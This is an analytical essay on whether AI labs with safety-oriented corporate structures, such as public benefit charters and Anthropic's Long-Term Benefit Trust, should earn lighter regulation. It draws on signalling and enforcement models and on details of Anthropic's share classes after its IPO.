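# Should lighter regulatory burdens be earned through safety-oriented corporate structure?

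## The proposal and the terms it uses

Several of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have placed their business partly under the control of a nonprofit or trust, or under a public-benefit charter. Their founders feared that a company answerable only to investors would compromise on safety. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, University of Minnesota professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) suggested that regulators could reward developers with stronger internal governance by waiving or loosening some requirements. In their example, where safety testing is required, regulators could give a developer with a preferred structure more freedom in designing its tests, or scrutinise them less often.

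Governance-contingent regulation places lighter burdens on a firm because of who owns it, who controls it or how it runs itself. These lighter burdens, called relief, may be fewer duties and inspections, lower taxes or less liability. A firm earns relief through a structural feature, which is a lasting arrangement of its legal form, control rights, profit rights or internal safety bodies. A policy that the next chief executive could drop does not count. The regulator also needs an entry test, which sets out what a firm must show to qualify, and a power of revocation, which lets it withdraw relief from firms that stop qualifying or misbehave.

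McDonnell and Rozenshtein start from the weakness of ordinary regulation. Officials know less about AI than the companies do, and the industry may win them over. Companies can move abroad, and governments that want AI for military use may not want to restrain it at all. The two also doubt that ordinary companies will restrain themselves, because under American corporate law, especially in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, directors must put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict. A lab with a different structure might restrain itself, but its rivals without those limits can raise more money and hire away its engineers. Lighter regulation for such labs would reduce this disadvantage.

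Two arguments for the proposal support different policies. The first is that a good structure replaces part of the regulator's work, so the regulator can sensibly do less. The second is that a good structure is expensive, and lighter regulation would offset the expense. If that were the only reason, the state could cover the expense another way and keep inspecting as before.

The stronger variants in the article mostly take the second route. Governments could prefer well-structured labs when awarding contracts, or give them access to patents and trade secrets held by a body set up for the purpose. At the extreme, the law could allow only labs with a preferred structure to develop AI, perhaps through a federal charter that a regulator could revoke for unsafe conduct. The regulator could also require labs to let it appoint directors or observers to their boards. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would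 limit the government to one or a few seats, so that officials get information and a voice but not control of the company.

They acknowledged that the strategy makes sense only if structure does something notable to discourage bad risk-taking, and they thought it was too early to tell whether the hybrids at OpenAI and Anthropic did so. Perhaps the greatest risk, they wrote, is that unusual governance "will lull regulators into a false sense of security" and bring less oversight than the public needs. Their account of OpenAI predates its reorganisation, but Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides from July of that year, still described the governance mechanisms at both labs as untested.

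### Corporate forms, and who can enforce them

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest rather than one's own. Cooley GO's *Fiduciary Duties* describes the two main parts of this duty for company directors. Loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own, and care requires them to make decisions in good faith and on adequate information. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation can vote directors out or sue them, but courts rarely second-guess a careful decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

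A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation's stated purposes. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Enforcement is limited. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the stock (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over this duty, so the people the company is meant to benefit have no claim. Every two years the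 company must report to shareholders on its progress, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A Delaware ruling of 29 July 2026 shows how much discretion this leaves directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash. It accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, down from a valuation of $15.50 in 2021, and so raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued. In an ordinary corporation, directors handing over control must follow a process reasonably designed to get shareholders the best available price. The court held that this standard, known as Revlon, cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. It then dismissed the case under a provision that protects any informed and disinterested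 decision unless nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, points out that the directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance the three interests, not because the record showed that the directors had balanced them. PBC status therefore frees directors to put a mission ahead of price but does little to make them do so. It is also not hard to give up, since in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote it had required for converting into or out of the form.

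McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already reached a similar view of the form, writing that a company can treat the public as a pretext when its true motive is profit. They put more hope in arrangements that change who chooses the directors. A purpose trust can do that. Most trusts hold property for named beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, define a purpose trust as one that trustees instead manage for a purpose. They helped to draft the best-known example in AI, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, its founder has to name someone else who can enforce it, and a regulator weighing such a trust would want to know who that is.

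### Regulating a model, a use or a company

An AI law needs a trigger, the fact that determines whom it covers. In California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, the trigger was a property of the model. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after amendment, cost over $100 million. In Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, the trigger was how the AI is used. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers and business users of AI that affects people's access to things like jobs, loans and insurance.

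Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that regulation should be triggered by characteristics of the company rather than by a model's training compute or use. They consider training compute a poor proxy for danger because newer methods get strong performance from small models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, probably fell well under California's compute threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also argue that rules on use come too late for hazards that arise in training and impose paperwork on too many businesses. On their reading of the Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to complete an impact assessment. Other risks don't come from any particular model, such as theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or a developer quietly dropping one of its internal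 safeguards.

A regulator that supervises only models has no reason to notice when a lab rewrites its charter. Governance-contingent regulation therefore requires at least some regulation of the company, though companies can be regulated without making the rules depend on their governance. As an example of a trigger for company-level regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending of $1 billion a year on AI research and development, regardless of the organization's legal form.

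### What the proposal is not

A startup below the same $1 billion threshold is exempt from the rules because regulation burdens small firms more heavily and because officials have limited time and expertise. The exemption depends on the startup's size, not on how well it is governed, so the startup loses it by growing past the threshold.

Relief for a good record is different again, because a firm earns it through its past conduct. For example, *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) describes tax authorities that start with persuasion and education, become more intrusive if a taxpayer resists, and should ease off once the taxpayer cooperates. The taxpayer's legal form does not affect this sequence.

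A legislator who believes that some structure makes labs safer could also require it of every lab. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law so that every AI startup must have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the field. The committee, modelled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of public companies, would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. Having one would not earn a company lighter regulation, so a useless committee would waste money but would not lead to fewer public inspections. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's most extreme variant, in which only companies with approved structures may build AI, is also a mandate, because every lawful developer would have an approved structure and none could be favoured for having one.

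### Responsive regulation, with a different trigger

McDonnell and Rozenshtein present their idea as a possible variant of responsive regulation. That approach takes its name from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book on when regulators should persuade and when they should punish. The book takes much of its answer from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to exploit the other although both do better by cooperating. A strategy called tit-for-tat does well in such games. The regulator cooperates first, punishes when the firm cheats, and forgives when the firm returns to compliance, so it loses only one round to a firm that always cheats.

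To make the threat credible, Ayres and Braithwaite gave the regulator a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion, where most cases stay, and can escalate to a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. An agency that can only revoke licences permanently can seldom do so, and firms know that. A second pyramid ranks ways of regulating a whole industry, from self-regulation up to detailed commands with automatic punishment. One of its middle steps is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them and punishes breaches. A lab that designed its own safety tests would be close to enforced self-regulation, provided somebody ratified the tests.

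Movement on either pyramid depends on conduct. Ayres and Braithwaite say that regulation should respond to "industry structure", but by this they mean things like the number of competing firms. Replacing conduct with corporate structure changes the scheme in several ways.

Considering corporate structure helps with timing, because a regulator can examine a charter or a trust before anything has gone wrong. A regulator using tit-for-tat reacts only after a company has betrayed it once, which is tolerable in nursing home inspections but perhaps not where a single failure could be catastrophic.

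The drawback is that a lab's structure doesn't change when its behaviour gets worse. A lab that starts to skimp on its tests still has the same trustees. A regulator that tracked conduct would increase the pressure, but one that relied on structure would not, unless it could also revoke relief because of conduct. It would then have to keep looking closely enough to notice, and relief in the form of less frequent scrutiny makes that harder.

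Lighter regulation could also weaken the people inside a firm who push for safety. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a company is a collection of people with different motives, and that regulation does much of its good by strengthening those who already want to comply. Nursing home staff and mine safety managers often tipped off inspectors about problems that head office would not pay to fix. One administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Safety committees and independent trustees are meant to play a similar role in an AI lab. If inspectors visited less often because a lab had these bodies, the bodies could lose some of the leverage that made them worth having.

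John Braithwaite has also doubted whether rewards suit regulation at all. His *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) argued that firms tend to game the rewards regulators offer, and that rewards work only when performance is easy to measure and the firm is weak relative to the regulator. Frontier developers fit these conditions badly, because a charter is easy to read but the safety it should produce is hard to measure, and the largest labs are powerful. Braithwaite made an exception for praise and letters of recognition, which he found fairly consistently useful. His *Responsive Regulation*, a later summary that shares the book's title, goes somewhat further and describes "pyramids of supports" that build on the strengths of industry leaders so that laggards follow, though a firm still has to do something well first.

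### Three grounds for relief

Outside AI, governments have long treated some organisations more leniently than others, on three main grounds. The first is legal form. American charities are the familiar example, though even for them form alone is not enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) grants tax exemption only to a body that is both organised and operated exclusively for exempt purposes. The second is a supervisor's rating. Bank examiners inspect each bank and grade its condition and management, and a good grade brings lighter treatment. The third is audited practice. Customs authorities, for example, speed up the cargo of traders whose security procedures they have checked.

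McDonnell and Rozenshtein's basic proposal relies on legal form, which is the easiest of the three to verify but the furthest removed from what a firm does day to day. They also suggest government-appointed directors, which would bring the proposal closer to the supervisor's rating, because an official on the board could begin to judge how the structure works in practice.

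## The argument for relief, premise by premise

The case for relief rests on five premises.

1. The structure makes a lab safer, or it reveals that the lab is safer than others.
2. A regulator can verify that the lab has the structure.
3. The structure lasts at least as long as the relief.
4. The duties that the regulator relaxes are ones that the structure replaces.
5. The gain from relief outweighs the risk it adds.

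An advocate who wants relief only to offset the expense of a good structure can drop premise 4. Premise 5 then becomes harder to defend, because nothing replaces the relaxed duties.

### Structure as cause and as signal

Premise 1 contains two claims that are easy to confuse, that a structure causes safety and that it signals safety. A structure causes safety if it changes what a lab decides. For example, directors chosen by a trust might delay a release that directors chosen by investors would have approved. A structure signals safety if careful labs are more likely than careless ones to adopt it. Founders who would have delayed the release anyway may accept such a trust because they expect to lose little by it. The trust then changes no decisions, but it still gives a regulator some evidence that the lab is careful.

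These claims call for different policies. If structure makes labs more careful, the regulator wants every lab to adopt it, especially the careless ones, and a legislature could simply require it. If structure only shows that a lab is already careful, it becomes less informative each time a careless lab adopts it, and requiring it of every lab would make it uninformative.

The legal scholar Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that these structures change much. Trustees or nonprofit directors may hold formal control, but investors, cloud providers and founders have informal control because they supply the money, computing power and knowledge the lab needs. Even trustees who care only about the public interest may give way if the lab would otherwise fail. Outsiders also know less than insiders, and some unsafe decisions come from failing to see a danger rather than from greed.

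Weiss is equally sceptical of caps on investors' profits. A cap matters little to a technology company that invests to get early access to models. It may even backfire, because stricter safety work can involve accepting losses now for a larger payoff later, and investors with capped profits have less reason to do that. Directors of ordinary Delaware corporations can already favour safety, without a special corporate form, if they can plausibly connect it to the company's long-term value.

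Weiss concludes that these structures are fragile, not that they can never work. An advocate can therefore reply that premise 1 only needs to hold under conditions that an entry test could specify. For example, the test might require that the trustees have their own technical advisers and that the lab not depend on a single investor for its computing power.

A structure can signal care only if it has a fair chance of constraining somebody. If everyone knows that a trust is powerless, a careless lab can set one up with almost no change to its plans, so having such a trust does not show good intentions.

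### When a structure works as a signal

The standard model of signalling comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot observe how productive job applicants are but can see how much education they have. In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education does not raise output, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to applicants whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to the rest, so reaching the threshold raises pay by 1.

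If the threshold is 1.5 units, reaching it costs the more productive applicants 0.75, which is less than the raise, and costs the others 1.5, which is more. Only the more productive applicants study, so the employer's belief about education is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. For the signal to work, the reward must be more than the signal costs one group and less than it costs the other.

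For AI labs, the reward is lighter regulation. Suppose that adopting a safety-oriented corporate structure costs a careful lab 20 units and a careless lab 80.

| Value of relief | Careful lab's net gain | Careless lab's net gain | Which labs adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −70 | Neither |
| 50 | 30 | −30 | Careful labs only |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | Both |

Generous relief weakens the test for receiving it. When relief is worth 50, only careful labs gain from adopting the structure, so a regulator can infer that a lab with it is careful. At 100, careless labs gain from adopting it too, and the regulator can infer nothing from it.

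The example assumes that the structure costs careless labs more. It could, because independent directors are more likely to block the plans of a lab that wants to cut corners. But legal fees and reluctant investors may cost both kinds of lab about the same. If those make up most of the cost, no amount of relief will separate careful labs from careless ones. Spence showed that such a market can still settle on a requirement that everyone meets and conveys no information.

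The argument also requires a structure that some labs would adopt and others would not. Spence imagined that applicants could get only one or three units of education. Everyone would be willing to get one unit and no one would be willing to get three, so education would not distinguish between applicants. PBC status alone may resemble the single unit, since it constrains directors so little. Full nonprofit control may resemble the three units for a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors.

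Two economists have worked out what a decision-maker should do when people can manipulate the evidence. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about how they would naturally behave. Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a simple equation:

observed feature = natural level + m × β × gaming ability

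Here β measures how strongly the decision depends on the feature, and m measures how easily people can manipulate the feature. A naive decision-maker studies data from before the rule existed and sets β at, for example, 1. People then game the rule, which makes the feature less informative, so the decision-maker keeps revising β until it matches the data produced under the rule, perhaps at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik proved that a still lower value, such as 0.6, gives more accurate decisions because it discourages gaming. But 0.6 is hard to maintain, because with less gaming the feature becomes more informative and the data seem to justify raising β to 0.75.

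A regulator would face the same temptation. If relief worth 50 attracted only careful labs, officials would see that the structure had a perfect record and might well raise relief to 100, which would lead careless labs to adopt the structure too. Officials would do better to commit in advance to less relief than the record appears to justify. The case for holding back is weaker if careless labs that adopt the structure to win relief become somewhat safer as a result.

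Regulating labs also differs from hiring. Spence's employers find out how productive their recruits are and correct their beliefs. A regulator concerned with rare disasters might rely on a useless signal for years before finding out. But Spence modelled applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and deal with officials repeatedly, so a lab that abuses a signal has more to lose.

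How much a structure reveals about a lab's intentions depends partly on when the lab chose it. Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age or a past record, which they cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their original structures before any regulator offered relief for them, so they cannot have chosen them to get relief. Their choices are therefore better evidence of the founders' intentions than the same choices would be if made after relief became available. They are weaker evidence of the intentions of whoever runs the lab ten years later.

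### Verifying the structure

The features of corporate structure that are easiest to verify may matter least. A regulator can establish who formally controls a company by reading its charter, trust deed and share register, but Weiss argues that policymakers should look instead at how power is actually distributed. Those documents don't show whether trustees would dare to overrule a chief executive whose departure would lead most of the staff to quit.

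The best reply is that informal control is often documented too. A lab's agreements with its investors and cloud providers show who could cut off its money or computing power, and on what terms, though staff loyalty is hard to document. A regulator could demand those agreements as part of the entry test and refuse relief for anything it cannot check. But reviewing them takes time and expertise, which would reduce what the regulator saves by inspecting less.

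### Making the structure last

In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to overhaul its corporate structure, and it completed a revised version of the overhaul about a year later. The episode shows how regulatory relief could outlast the structure that justified it. A lab might have lighter duties while it trains a model, then drop the structure before releasing the model.

The signalling example suggests why even a careful lab might do so. The lab's cost of 20 may reflect a time when it needed little outside money. If investors later demand more control and the cost rises to 60, the lab will no longer keep the structure in return for relief worth 50. Raising relief to 90 would give it reason to stay, but would also attract careless labs, whose cost is 80.

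An advocate can answer that relief at least gives labs a reason to keep a structure they might otherwise abandon, and that regulators can revoke the relief if a lab abandons the structure anyway. Revocation works well for duties that a regulator can restore in time, such as a quarterly inspection, but badly for supervision of a training run, because officials cannot go back and observe a run that has finished. A lab could reduce the problem by giving notice before it changes its charter, though notice would not help if the trustees kept their legal powers but stopped using them.

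### Matching the relief to the structure

A structure such as the LTBT changes who chooses the directors, but many safety duties serve another purpose. Incident reports, for example, let officials and other labs learn from a failure, and independent trustees do not give outsiders that information.

Weiss distinguishes two sources of unsafe conduct that help sort the duties. In a conflict problem, managers see a danger but put profit first, while in a competence problem they fail to see it. Disinterested directors may help with conflicts, but they have no obvious advantage in spotting technical dangers. On this view, a regulator might check less often whether a lab is following its own testing plan, since the main worry is that managers will be tempted to skip steps, but it should not stop outside experts from looking for flaws the lab has missed.

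McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested letting well-structured labs design their own safety tests, but the argument for relief only partly supports this. Good directors could prevent a lab from choosing an easy test to speed up a release. They would not help if the lab chose a bad test because nobody there knew of a better one.

Relief could instead be a bargain, applied to an unrelated requirement. *Regulatory Dealing*, a paper on American environmental enforcement, models an agency that tolerates violations in some contexts to induce greater compliance in others. An AI regulator could similarly relax a minor paperwork duty in exchange for a structure it valued. This avoids the matching problem, but it makes sense only if the structure improves safety and the lab would not have adopted it without the relief.

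### Weighing the gain against the added risk

Suppose there are 200 labs, 100 careful and 100 careless, and that 90 of the careful labs and 30 of the careless ones have the structure. These figures are also invented. Of the 120 labs with the structure, 90 are careful, so a regulator that sees that a lab has the structure can raise its estimate of the probability that the lab is careful from 0.5 to 0.75.

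Now suppose that relief saves 30 per lab. It adds expected harm of 5 if the lab is careful and 200 if it is careless. The expected harm from giving relief to a lab with the structure is:

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 200 = 53.75

That is well above the saving of 30, so the regulator should refuse, even though the structure is good evidence of care. To break even, the probability that the lab is careful must reach about 0.87. With 90 careful labs holding the structure, that allows about 13 of the 100 careless labs to have it, instead of 30. The general rule is:

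break-even probability = (H − S) / (H − h)

H is the harm that relief adds at a careless lab, h is the harm it adds at a careful one, and S is the saving.

The entry test is much harder to pass when relief could contribute to a catastrophe. If relief adds expected harm of 2,000 at a careless lab instead of 200, the break-even probability rises to almost 0.99, and the test fails if more than about one careless lab in a hundred has the structure. This is because the direct saving cannot exceed what the relaxed duty used to cost, while the harm has no comparable limit. Hardly any structural feature could be informative enough to pass the test for a duty that guards against mass casualties.

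Relief can be worthwhile for milder duties, because H counts only the harm added by relaxing a particular duty, not all the harm a careless lab might do. If relaxing some reporting duty added expected harm of 100 at a careless lab, the expected harm from relief would be 28.75, just under the saving. The same corporate structure could therefore justify relief from one duty but not from another.

The result also changes if adopting the structure leads some careless labs to behave like careful ones. Under the original figures, relief breaks even if the structure reforms about half of the careless labs that adopt it. If relief is so generous that all 200 labs adopt, the break-even share rises to about three-quarters. If the structure reformed nearly all careless adopters, generous relief would be attractive because it would draw in the labs that most needed reform.

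Reform would also reduce the harm a lab does in areas that the relief does not cover. The regulator can credit relief with that benefit only if the lab would otherwise have rejected or abandoned the structure, because relief for a lab that would have kept its trust anyway does not change how the trust works.

In practice a regulator would not know the numbers, because there are too few frontier developers to estimate how often careless labs adopt a structure, and any estimate made before relief exists will be too low if relief leads more of them to adopt one. Relief from liability could also increase the harm a careless lab does, by making misconduct more profitable. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) showed that when deterrence is weak and companies profit from harmful conduct, reducing penalties for companies with compliance programmes can increase total harm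 in this way.

However, the saving of 30 may leave out the most important benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one lab's caution achieves little if equally capable rivals race ahead. Relief that helped careful labs keep up could reduce the danger from the industry as a whole, which might be worth far more than the paperwork saved. But this benefit depends on the relief going to careful labs, and if a quarter of it goes to careless ones, it speeds them up too.

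Weiss warns that unusual structures may also deter the investors and engineers a startup needs, and so slow useful innovation along with dangerous work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that innovation may slow but think this may be worthwhile to reduce existential risks, a defence that holds only if the structure does reduce them.

### Making relief depend on the record

The regulator could let labs keep relief only while they behave well, rather than deciding once and waiting, as assumed so far. The economist Winston Harrington developed the standard model of this kind of enforcement in 1988 to explain why firms often complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

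In the model, as Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe it in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of moving back.

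In one version of the experiment, complying cost 200 per period. A firm in the strict group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so cheating cost it 150 on average, and it would do better to cheat if only that period mattered. But a firm that complied and passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where cheating cost only 10 on average. That prospect made compliance the better choice. Economists call this leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce.

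The model poses a problem for relief because firms with intermediate compliance costs comply in the strict group to get out of it, then cheat once they are in the lenient group. Demotion does not deter them, because the worst it brings is having to comply, and they would have to comply anyway to avoid demotion. Firms with very low costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates. With compliance costs at 200, participants in the strict group broke the rules 49% of the time when they had a 10% chance of escape after passing an inspection, and 37% of the time when the chance was 90%. The higher chance of escape reduced violations, but by less than the theory predicted. In the lenient group, participants broke the rules more than 85% of the time in both cases.

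Demotion is a stronger threat if strict status itself harms a firm. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels serious or repeat offenders under its clean-air rules "high priority violators" and treats them more severely. In a working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) estimated that the label costs an average plant as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, possibly because it damages the plant's reputation. If so, a plant in good standing has a reason to comply that Harrington's model leaves out.

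The final version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), simulates what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To hold damage constant, the agency would have to raise fines by 519%. These estimates come from a model fitted to data on thousands of industrial plants, and they make a strong case that a firm's record should affect how a regulator treats it.

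The lesson applies only partly to AI labs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. An AI regulator would know little about how labs differ or about their compliance costs. The model also assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a firm is complying, and no current safety test can guarantee that.

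Even so, a record could correct some of the mistakes of an entry test based on structure. A careless lab might set up a trust and win relief, then lose it after a failed inspection. With fewer inspections, that could take a while. At the 20% chance of inspection that Cason and Gangadharan used for their lenient group, a lab that cheated constantly would be caught in the fifth period on average.

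## The structures AI labs have adopted

Among the largest American AI developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have given a trust or a nonprofit the power to choose directors. A regulator that wanted to lighten the rules for companies with safety-oriented structures could learn from these two examples, which differ in most of their details.

AI labs have adopted four kinds of structural features. A company's purpose and legal form determine what its directors must consider. Election rights determine who appoints and removes those directors. Limits on profit reduce what investors can gain from a risky decision. Internal safety bodies review particular decisions, such as whether to release a model, and some can block a release.

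### Anthropic's purpose and shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. American securities law requires a company that sells stock to the public to describe who controls it, and Anthropic had until then kept much of this private. Four days before the first public filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the LTBT could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

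Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, so its directors owe the three-way balancing duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states that the public benefit they must weigh is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

Going public made the balancing duty easier to enforce. Shareholders of a private PBC need 2% of the stock to sue, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave shortly before the offering. In a listed PBC, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Shareholders could sue directors for neglecting returns as easily as for neglecting safety.

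Anthropic also reports on its purpose more often and more openly than Delaware requires. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company has promised to publish annually, assesses progress under five headings, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the LTBT. Unless the charter requires the annual report, management could drop it, so it is a policy rather than a structural feature.

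Votes and money go to different people. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
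| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

### The trust's share

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would most want a regulator to notice the Class T share, because it takes most board seats out of investors' hands. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the LTBT elects four of the seven directors, with an additional approval requirement for one of those seats, and that the general vote elects the other three.

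A trust with the right to elect most of a company's directors may still lack a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out who had elected each director on the board in early October 2026. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. A regulator that checked only the charter would not have known that the trust's directors lacked a majority.

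The trustees are separate from the directors. The LTBT has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. When the LTBT appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The other three trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

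None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, though Anthropic lists that field among the trust's intended areas of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In Weiss's terms, such trustees are better placed to correct a conflict of interest than to spot a technical danger. Their main role is to appoint directors, though, and they could choose people who know more than they do.

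The trustees' direct powers are narrow. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. The charter that loops examined also entitled it to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, but the trustees can't veto the release of a model.

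### The founders' share

The single Class F share gives the seven co-founders a majority of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the three board seats the trust does not fill. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Their combined holdings are roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is about five times their financial stake.

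If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so other shareholders decide. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

This kind of founder control protects Anthropic from investors who want faster returns, but it is common in technology companies whose founders make no claim about safety. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Founders who care only about keeping their jobs want such shares too. A regulator can therefore learn little from the Class F share about whether a lab is careful, even if these founders use it to protect the mission.

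Anthropic does not cap what investors can earn, and its Class A and Class N shares carry the same claim on profits. The company put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake. These gifts change who receives part of the gains, but they don't reduce what other investors would earn from a profitable, unsafe release.

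By Zinner's account, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, all without ordinary votes. The company's largest suppliers of computing power therefore have no say in board elections, but their contracts could also give them influence. Google had agreed to provide further financing on certain conditions, and Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner notes that suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses payments, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights as pressure. Weiss would call this informal control, which the table of share classes does not show.

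### Who can override or end the trust

When Anthropic first described the LTBT publicly in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a failsafe in case the trust itself went wrong.

The details were not public for years. The pre-offering charter did not let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, and loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public. The trust was also party to a non-public voting agreement, which loops thought might have restricted whom the trust could appoint.

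The new structure gives insiders a larger role. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the LTBT. The employees would probably do so through their Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections. Weiss counted staff loyalty as a form of informal control, and the new structure gives employees a formal vote as well.

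There is a reasonable case for this. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know far more about its models than outside trustees do. If the trustees drifted from their purpose or fell under somebody's influence, the staff might be the first to notice. The founders cannot use the override alone, so they have to persuade the staff who would carry out their proposals.

But the founders and employees who can override the trust are also the people an independent trust is supposed to check. Most employees of a company like Anthropic own stock, so if the trust's directors delayed a valuable release on safety grounds, both groups would lose money. A regulator could not treat the LTBT as a final authority while that override exists, and would need to know what vote it requires and which matters it covers.

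Once the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's report explains. Companies once widely used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace every director at one annual meeting. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic from that point. On that view, the trust would be most powerful at some unknown future date, while a regulator granting relief now would be relying on the trust's weaker current position.

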